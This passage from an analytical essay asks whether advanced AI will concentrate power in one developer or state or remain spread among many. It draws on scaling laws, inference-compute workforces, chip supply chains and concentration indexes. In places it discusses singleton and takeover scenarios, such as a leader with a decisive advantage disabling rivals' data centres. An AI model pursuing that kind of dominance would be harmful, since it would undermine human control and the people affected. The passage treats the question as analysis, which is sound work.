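Central control could also work better for AIs than for people. Large organisations pass orders and reports through many layers of managers because people can only read and listen so fast. AIs could exchange far more information, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might in some quite literal sense talk to every employee. This weakens one of the ordinary reasons for expecting many powers, which is that firms and states have often stopped growing partly because large ones are hard to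 run and full of people pursuing their own interests. A firm made of like-minded copies might grow much larger before it had those problems.

The societies-of-minds argument could still support having many owners if no single organisation could reproduce the useful variety among AIs. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together, even with different instructions. If copies of one model kept making the same mistakes, the leading organisation would have to trade with outsiders whose AIs thought differently. If new instructions and some specialised training were enough to fix this, the leader could create its own variety and keep the gains.

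### Competition between AI companies

In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, argues from the current market that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. As his interviewers summarise his reasoning, language models lack the network effects that lock people into an operating system, and the cost of switching between them can stay near zero. Users once chose Windows because it had the most programs, and programmers wrote for it because it had the most users. A company that switches AI models gives up much less. Naam adds that competition among several closed developers "erodes the possibility of monopoly", and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, erode it further.

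I think this is roughly right about customers, but it leaves out costs. A natural monopoly is an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes. The one-off cost of training favours large companies, which can spread it over more customers. But the cost of running the model grows with use, so the largest developer doesn't get everything cheaper. A few big suppliers seem more likely than one or hundreds. Switching suppliers may also become harder once an AI agent has spent years learning how a customer's business works.

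Genewein and colleagues give another reason to expect competition. They estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that needs a billion dollars of compute today would need about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They think it highly likely that customers will come to treat suppliers of such work as interchangeable. But they make an exception for adversarial situations, where people may need the very best AI. A struggle for supremacy is one of these situations, so last year's model may be of little help in it, even if it is cheap.

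Naam's claim also concerns only the number of frontier developers, any of which might still answer to a government able to break it up.

### If takeoff is very fast

If AI research accelerated so much that it made decades of progress in a few months, the market argument would be the first to fail. Customers can't switch to an equally good AI from a rival if there isn't one, and a new competitor needs time to raise money and build data centres. Competition would also do little to restrain a leader that had stopped selling its best models.

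Hanson's argument would hold if rapid growth depended on trade among many companies, as industrial growth did, but not if one company's AIs could make thousands of small discoveries before any of them leaked. Drexler concedes a similar limit to his own model, writing that steep acceleration driven by proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competing groups and in effect centralise strong capabilities in a leader. There would still be many services, but one organisation might own all the best ones. The societies-of-minds argument holds at any speed of growth, but only because it never ruled out a single owner.

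A fast takeoff assumes away one obstacle to a singleton, the slow doubling time, but it doesn't guarantee a long enough lead. If capability doubles every week, a rival one week behind is still half as capable as the leader, though a rival three months behind is thousands of times weaker. Stopping other people would also remain difficult. Even an enormously superior AI would have to disable data centres it didn't own, in countries with armies and sometimes nuclear weapons, before their governments understood what was happening and reacted.

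## What scaling laws say about the value of more compute

The arguments for one AI and for many both depend on what a developer gains by having more compute than its rivals. Scaling laws give the most precise answer anyone has, though only for one kind of gain. A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its error, called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As developers spend more compute on training, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

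*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *L*₀

*L* is the loss on text the model has not seen, and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above this floor is the reducible error. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible error shrinks as compute grows, and the constant *A* sets its overall size.

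*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models loss as *L*₀ + *AC*^(−α), where *C* is the number of operations, *A* = 1070, α = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7. This gives a loss of about 1.90 at 10^24 operations, 1.84 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.06 and the second by 0.04, although the second takes ten times as much additional compute.

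### Where the exponent comes from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made this kind of curve famous. Their exponent was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. (Gundlach and colleagues quote it as 0.057, which would make the cut 12 per cent.)

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated two things that compute pays for, a bigger model and more training text. Their fit, which people call the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, was:

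*L* = 1.6934 + 406.4 / *N*^0.3392 + 410.7 / *D*^0.2849

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. If the developer chooses the best split, both fractions shrink at the same rate as each other when the budget grows. The exponent for compute is then the product of the two exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.155, which gives the 30 per cent figure.

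Kaplan's 11 per cent and Hoffmann's 30 per cent are reductions in different quantities, so we cannot infer from them that compute is nearly three times as valuable under Hoffmann's law. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, so their figure is a reduction in the whole loss. Hoffmann's is a reduction only in the part above the floor. Under Hoffmann's law, the whole loss falls by just 3 per cent between 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

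Hoffmann's fit also contained a mistake. The team had used three methods, and the third disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), refitted the curve to 240 data points and got noticeably different constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the error to the routine that searched for the best fit and to rounding in the published numbers. Fixing both brought the third method into line. The 2025 paper also found that the original advice on how to divide compute between model size and data was robust. The curve's general shape is therefore fairly secure, but α is not known precisely enough to support forecasts that depend on its second digit.

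### Why followers catch up on error

Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute at Hoffmann's exponent and about a million times at Kaplan's. Either way, a leader needs far more compute than its rivals to stay a little ahead on this measure.

Gundlach and colleagues work out what that implies for a developer with very little money. They imagine a leader and a "meek" developer who both start with $1,000 for training. Hardware gives everyone 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's budget never grows, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. If *g* is the yearly growth that both share and *i* is the growth in the leader's spending, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

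Δ*L* = *A*(*g*^*t* × *C*₀)^(−α) − *A*((*g* × *i*)^*t* × *C*₀)^(−α)

*C*₀ is the compute they both start with. Both terms shrink towards zero, the leader's sooner, so the gap first widens and then closes. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, although the leader is by then using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the follower. With Kaplan's exponent, the gap peaks after roughly ten years, so the follower still catches up, but much later.

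People who only want to use AI catch up even faster in this model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a given AI model falls ninefold a year. Someone who can afford to run a model ten times larger benefits from about a hundred times as much training compute, and can soon afford to use the best model there is. This helps customers, but we can infer little from it about the balance of power, because the owner can still refuse to sell access.

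The real-world data are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the cheaper models were closing the gap on a difficult multiple-choice exam. When they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or even growing.

Gundlach and colleagues' model also assumes that every AI is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. They say they are unsure whether the model holds for AIs that learn by trial and error or from data that other AIs produce, methods that now matter a great deal.

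### Why a small difference can still decide a long task

Suppose an AI has to complete 100 steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the job. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent, it finishes 61 per cent of the time. The table also shows how much more compute this improvement would take if mistakes per step fell in proportion to reducible error, using Hoffmann's exponent.

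| Success per step | Training compute | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1× | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.3% | 10× | 50% | 0.09% | 99 steps |
| 99.5% | about 90× | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |

Sceptics about singletons can cite the last column, where 90 times the compute only doubles the length of task the AI can manage, while believers can cite the 1,000-step column, where the better AI succeeds about 150 times as often. Both readings are correct, but the arithmetic exaggerates the believers' point because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never notices and repairs one. Real agents test their code and go back when it fails.

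Some of the same researchers returned to this problem a year after *Meek Models*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a follower catches up with the leader depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, a follower whose compute keeps growing will eventually close the gap, however much faster the leader's compute grows. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length rises much faster than that, so on that measure the gap does not close.

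Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. Her agent can't be more than 100 per cent accurate, so as models improve she will care less and less whether she has the most expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest job he can, so a bigger model will always be worth something to him.

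Broad capability may grow with the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite work that combined many tests into a single index, which rose by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. On that index, a leader with ten times its rival's compute stays a fixed number of points ahead. Its lead widens only if the ratio keeps growing, which requires enough revenue to keep paying for ever larger training runs.

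A contest between rivals is harder to classify. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so expensive chess computers no longer have an advantage at beating humans, but the better engine may still win when two engines play each other. Fogelson and colleagues point out that where only rank matters, as with a contract that goes to the best model, the leader could keep collecting the whole reward even as its margin shrank to almost nothing. A struggle for supremacy could work the same way. But luck also affects who wins, so a tiny advantage between nearly equal sides may be worth very little.

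Even when the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first. Being certain to catch up in fifteen years doesn't help a follower if the leader can end the contest in five.

### Compute as a workforce

Everything so far concerns compute spent on making a model. The same chips can also run it, and there the returns look quite different.

More inference compute can let a single AI think for longer or run more copies of it. Thinking for longer helps, but Fogelson and colleagues report that the benefit tends to level off, and that the effect on task length has so far diminished sharply. The number of copies grows in proportion to the chips, so ten times the chips will run ten times as many.

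In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *Live Science*. The problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, carried a million-dollar prize. The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century without a break. The case shows that a company can do that much work in less than four days, but it doesn't establish that results rise in proportion to the number of agents, because nobody has shown that 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long.

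How nearly proportional the returns are depends on the work. Thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches to a proof at once, but they can't make a month-long experiment finish in a day. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens to economic returns when one side can afford many more workers than the other.

The number of copies of a model that a company can run may matter more to the singleton debate than the scaling exponent. Doubling training compute removes about 10 per cent of the reducible error, whereas doubling inference compute can nearly double the workforce of AI copies. A company with ten times its rival's chips could therefore do ten times as much research, hacking or weapons design with a model of the same quality. Diminishing returns to training don't imply diminishing returns to owning compute, so it matters a lot who owns it.

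### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Frontier developers rarely publish their models' losses, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

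OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

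A scaling law would suggest the opposite. If compute grows by a fixed percentage each year, reducible error also shrinks by a fixed percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last.

Part of the break could be a measurement problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. The blog's writer thinks Ord could be right but doubts it.

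The size of the improvement is also hard to determine. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. Nobody knows the floor for this sample, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes this limitation. At Hoffmann's exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times the compute if the floor were zero, and about 70 times if it were 0.6. Hoffmann's exponent comes from different text and may not fit OpenAI's code at all, so neither number is an estimate of what OpenAI did.

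### Whether the gain came from compute or from methods

A developer can lower its model's loss by using more compute or by using better methods to get more out of the compute it has. A leader can keep those methods secret, which would weaken Hanson's case for shared growth.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers an undramatic explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and had plenty of unused compute to apply it to. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit together. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that other explanations have to beat it.

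If gw is right, the fast fall in loss was mostly a one-off and should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki expects more, and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The next few models should help settle this. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate with no backlog left, something else must be driving it, and AI-run research would be an obvious candidate.

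Better methods have been worth a lot in the past. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known model designs and the best public training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text gave the same performance with a twelfth of the compute, and better model design gave it with a little over a quarter. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han warn that large models may depend less on carefully chosen text. They also think the main value of better design was in making huge training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

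A better training method can make up for a much smaller budget. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the start-up Magic, describes matching the loss of the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around half a million dollars. Magic then spent about $4 million on a model with a lower loss than any open one, which it estimates would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. Magic has few chips, so its results should worry any leader who is counting on compute alone, though a rich company that found the same method could use it on a far larger scale.

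*Meek Models* depends heavily on the assumption that methods spread. If the leader instead kept every algorithmic improvement to itself and the follower benefited only from better hardware, the gap in loss after ten years would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09, with the other numbers unchanged. The gap would still close eventually, but most people would not find that reassuring. A delay would hurt the follower much less than permanent secrecy. If each year's improvements reached the follower a year late, it would always have 2.8 times less effective compute than if it had them at once, but the effect on the loss would fade as both sides approached the floor.

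Fogelson and colleagues also accept that secret methods and private data could slow followers substantially, but they argue that convergence still happens in the long run if some progress is shared.

Sharing new methods doesn't help all developers equally either, because many methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a new design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one that is 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If two developers read about the design on the same day, the one with more compute would gain more from it. Open publication would still narrow the gap between them compared with secrecy.

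### From error to capability, and from capability to power

Loss is only a partial guide to what an AI can do. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses rewards.

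Models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight models that reason before answering, capability at a constant loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. This may not be true of closed frontier models.

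The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two broad indexes of capability did not break theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use the chance to write more before answering. If the hypothesis is correct, a developer could have a big lead in loss but a much smaller one in what its AI gets done.

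Progress has been uneven since developers turned to reasoning models. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a speed-up on broad measures of capability around that time, but none on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

Larsen and colleagues give an example of how far a model's loss and its ability can diverge. They say it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". This model would have a very high loss on ordinary text, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing a "Z", but it could still design a weapon or run a company. Yudkowsky made a related complaint about OpenAI's chart, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

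Power is even harder to infer from a scaling law, because it depends on how many copies of a model its owner can run, what rivals and governments have, and whether anyone can switch the machines off. The formula includes none of these factors.

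## Who controls AI compute, and how much it sets them apart

A handful of companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and none of them has close to half. Google owned about a quarter of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI, probably the largest user among frontier developers, had 10 to 15 per cent of the compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The makers of AI chips and of chipmaking machines have far fewer competitors.

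### From the lithography machine to the developer

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on silicon. A foundry uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Data-centre owners buy the finished chips by the thousand and use them or rent them to developers.

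| Stage | Serious suppliers | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | 1 | ASML (Netherlands), all sales |
| Making the leading AI chips | 1, with Samsung and Intel well behind | TSMC (Taiwan), nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix (South Korea), over half in 2025 |
| Chip design | about 5 | Nvidia (US), up to two-thirds of installed capacity |
| Owning the chips | 5 | Google (US), about 25% |
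| Frontier developers | 5 in the US, several in China | OpenAI (US), 10–15% of compute in operation |

ASML and TSMC are the closest to monopolies, but neither builds frontier AI. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and has no obvious reason to help one of them eliminate the others. Its position matters more to governments, which can restrict whom it sells to.

Nvidia is dominant but less secure. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), a think-tank analysis, estimates that Nvidia made roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide, and that these provide as much as two-thirds of the computing capacity. Google's own chips, called TPUs, are the main alternative. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about a third of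 what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in an average quarter this year. (The H100 dates from 2022 and serves as a unit here. A chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second counts as two H100-equivalents.)

Developers have also spread their orders over several chip companies. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts of contracted compute for OpenAI, of which 10 are Nvidia systems, 10 are custom chips from Broadcom and 6 are from AMD.

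At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to a longform.social repost of a news report on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that the five together owned 71 per cent of the world total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These are mostly the companies that already led cloud computing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own about 55 per cent of AI compute and, according to CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*, 58 per cent of all capacity in the largest class of data centres.

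No company has had the largest AI data centre for long. According to Epoch AI's data, the record for computing power changed hands seven times between August 2024 and May 2026, among Google, SpaceXAI (the former xAI), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The record doubled every seven months. In November 2026, the site with the largest electrical power capacity was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its chips can draw about 1,037 megawatts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

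Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, while Google and Meta rent out much of what they own or use it for other purposes. The compute that competing developers can use is therefore a better basis for comparing them than the compute they own.

### An index of concentration

The standard way to measure concentration is to square each holder's share and add up the squares. This index is 1 if one holder has everything and 0.2 if five holders have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would give the same index.

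Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers. The last two columns follow from its middle estimates:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 0.081 |
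| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squared shares add up to 0.22, about what four or five equal developers would give. That is above 0.18, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. But it is far below the index if one company held 90 per cent of the compute, which would be above 0.8.

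The index for owners is between 0.12 and 0.14, depending on how the remaining 29 per cent is divided and assuming that no owner in that group is larger than Oracle. This is equivalent to seven or eight equal owners. Both indexes therefore support expecting a few holders rather than one.

The developer figure has several limitations. It leaves out Chinese developers and everyone else outside the top five, and including them would lower it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) states that the estimates involve some guesswork. They are especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta, and DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. The index also treats the companies as independent, although Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of the two years before that.

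The picture by country is very different. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. They also found that companies had rapidly gained share from governments and universities. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and covers chips that China makes itself. It finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. (The drop from 15 to 10 need not be a real decline, since the two methods count different things.)

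With national shares of 72 and 10 per cent, the index for countries is at least 0.53, which means compute is more concentrated than if two countries each held half. It is spread across several American companies but concentrated within the United States. If compute alone produced a singleton, it would be easier to imagine the American government at the top of it than any one developer.

### Why several companies can stay in the race

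Large AI developers can spread the fixed cost of training over more customers, and they get chips more cheaply. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among developers, but also economies of scale that could make the market more concentrated later. They were concerned that the market might tip towards one firm, and that companies would integrate up and down the supply chain.

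High fixed costs have so far kept small companies out, but several large companies can afford them, so no single one has taken over. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. These companies can draw on other profitable businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on investors and future revenue. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in July 2026 it planned to spend $856 billion on compute, up from $600 billion in February. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Obligations on this scale could bankrupt either company if its revenue fell short, and a collapse would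 probably leave the industry more concentrated.

Suppliers gain from having several buyers. Nvidia's five largest customers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. A single buyer could demand much lower prices, so a supplier that expects to be in business in ten years has good reason to keep selling to the runner-up as well as the leader.

AI developers also get compute from their rivals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $276 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Google's share is the largest, at about $121 billion. SpaceXAI has rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. These deals would be odd if the suppliers believed second place was worthless. They may not believe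 it, or they may need the money now and expect someone else to rent to Anthropic if they don't.

A developer that rents compute risks losing it. If Google took back everything it rents out and gave its whole fleet to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had about three times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Anthropic would have lost one of its main suppliers. Google would also lose a huge amount of revenue and invite lawsuits, so this is unlikely in normal times. But a company that thought it was weeks from a decisive strategic advantage might not care about a lawsuit. This is one of the few ways in which the distribution of usable compute could change very quickly, and the index for developers does not reflect it. Anthropic seems to want some protection. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company's stock-market filing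 reveals plans for its own data centres.

### What a bottleneck gives a state

A state can use a bottleneck in the supply chain by forbidding sales to its rivals. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced lithography machines to China. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, China's own versions of these machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Until then SMIC, the country's leading foundry, cannot pack transistors much more densely than it does now, and TSMC can fit about twice as many into the same area.

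Memory is an even tighter constraint at present. Huawei's chips have relied on stockpiled and smuggled memory from South Korean companies, because Chinese producers are only starting to make the high-bandwidth kind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are more powerful, that equals 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which gives Huawei a share of less than 4 per cent. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it that year, its share would reach only about 11 per cent.

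Forecasts of Chinese industry several years ahead deserve some scepticism, but the conclusion for this year doesn't depend on the exact number of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the export controls, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and also put Huawei's computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Controls on the chips themselves are looser and less consistent. In May 2026 the American government approved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled because the Chinese government had not cleared them, according to Forkast. Tom's Hardware reports that the two governments' conditions also conflict, since American regulators require Chinese customers to use these chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia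 describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Part of the present gap is therefore China's own choice, presumably to guarantee Huawei a market.

The controls are also incomplete. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can generally rent compute abroad legally too. The estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute excludes both smuggled and rented chips. But smuggling would have to grow to millions of chips to close much of the gap. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

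Supply bottlenecks are much more useful for slowing a rival than for controlling it. The export controls have set back China's computing power by years, but they don't allow the American government to inspect a Chinese data centre or switch it off. They have also given China a strong motive to replace every foreign part. The American government does not own the bottlenecks, either. The chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, the chips from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea, so it needs its allies' cooperation. A war over Taiwan would cut off America's own supply, though China would suffer more, as Epoch AI rates it 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

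### Why buying up the rest is so hard

The Colossus 2 data center cost about $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At that price, a company or government trying to corner the market would pay roughly $640 billion for all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents. A large state could afford this, and a few companies might be able to borrow that much.

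Someone who bought every existing AI chip at the start of 2026 would own less than half of the world's AI computing power by December, because Nvidia alone will ship more during the year than the whole world had at the start. To stay dominant, they would have to buy most of the new production every year, competing with customers who can bid hundreds of billions of dollars themselves.

A company trying to gain a dominant share of AI compute would push up prices. Epoch AI suggests that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of a 30 per cent increase in the cost of renting AI chips in early 2026, when the two companies were only trying to grow faster than the industry.

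Turning money into working compute is also slow. In July 2026, less than 5 per cent of the chips in the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell projects that Air Street Press tracks were running, and about 80 per cent had only been announced. OpenAI has contracts for 26 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. Air Street Press lists power, land, cooling, permits and debt among the current causes of delay. SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 unusually fast, going from no working chips in February 2025 to more than a million H100-equivalents about seventeen months later. It did this partly by putting gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach its full 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

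Slow concentration is more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the two companies would still be rivals. The trend would also have to slow once they used most of the world's compute, because they could then add more only as fast as factories produced it. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and would have to more than double annually to keep quadrupling the leaders' compute. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

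Buying a near-monopoly on compute within the next few years would be hard but not impossible. The easiest routes to one would be mergers, a financial crash that left one strong buyer, or a government taking over several developers.

### The same lead, in errors and in workers

OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic, the third-ranked developer, at the end of 2025. The scaling formula shows what that ratio is worth if both companies devote the same share of their compute to one training run and use equally good methods. With Hoffmann's exponent, the part of the error that more compute can remove changes by a factor of

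1.46^(−0.155) ≈ 0.94

so OpenAI's model would have about 6 per cent less reducible error. If Anthropic's run used 10^26 operations, the two losses would be about 1.800 and 1.794. In the earlier example of an AI that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, the same improvement would raise the figure to 99.06 per cent, and the length of task it could finish half the time would grow from 69 steps to 73.

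If both companies used their chips to run copies of equally demanding models, OpenAI could run 46 per cent more of them. For every 100,000 AI workers at Anthropic, there would be 146,000 at OpenAI. The same chips give a small advantage in quality and a large one in numbers, and the difference grows with the ratio:

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Reduction in reducible error | Ratio of AI workers |
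|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (first and third) | 1.46 | 6% | 1.46 |
| OpenAI and SpaceXAI (first and fifth) | 2.8 | 15% | 2.8 |
| Google, if it used every chip it owns, and Anthropic | 4.2 | 20% | 4.2 |
| All compute in the US and all compute in China | 7.2 | 26% | 7.2 |

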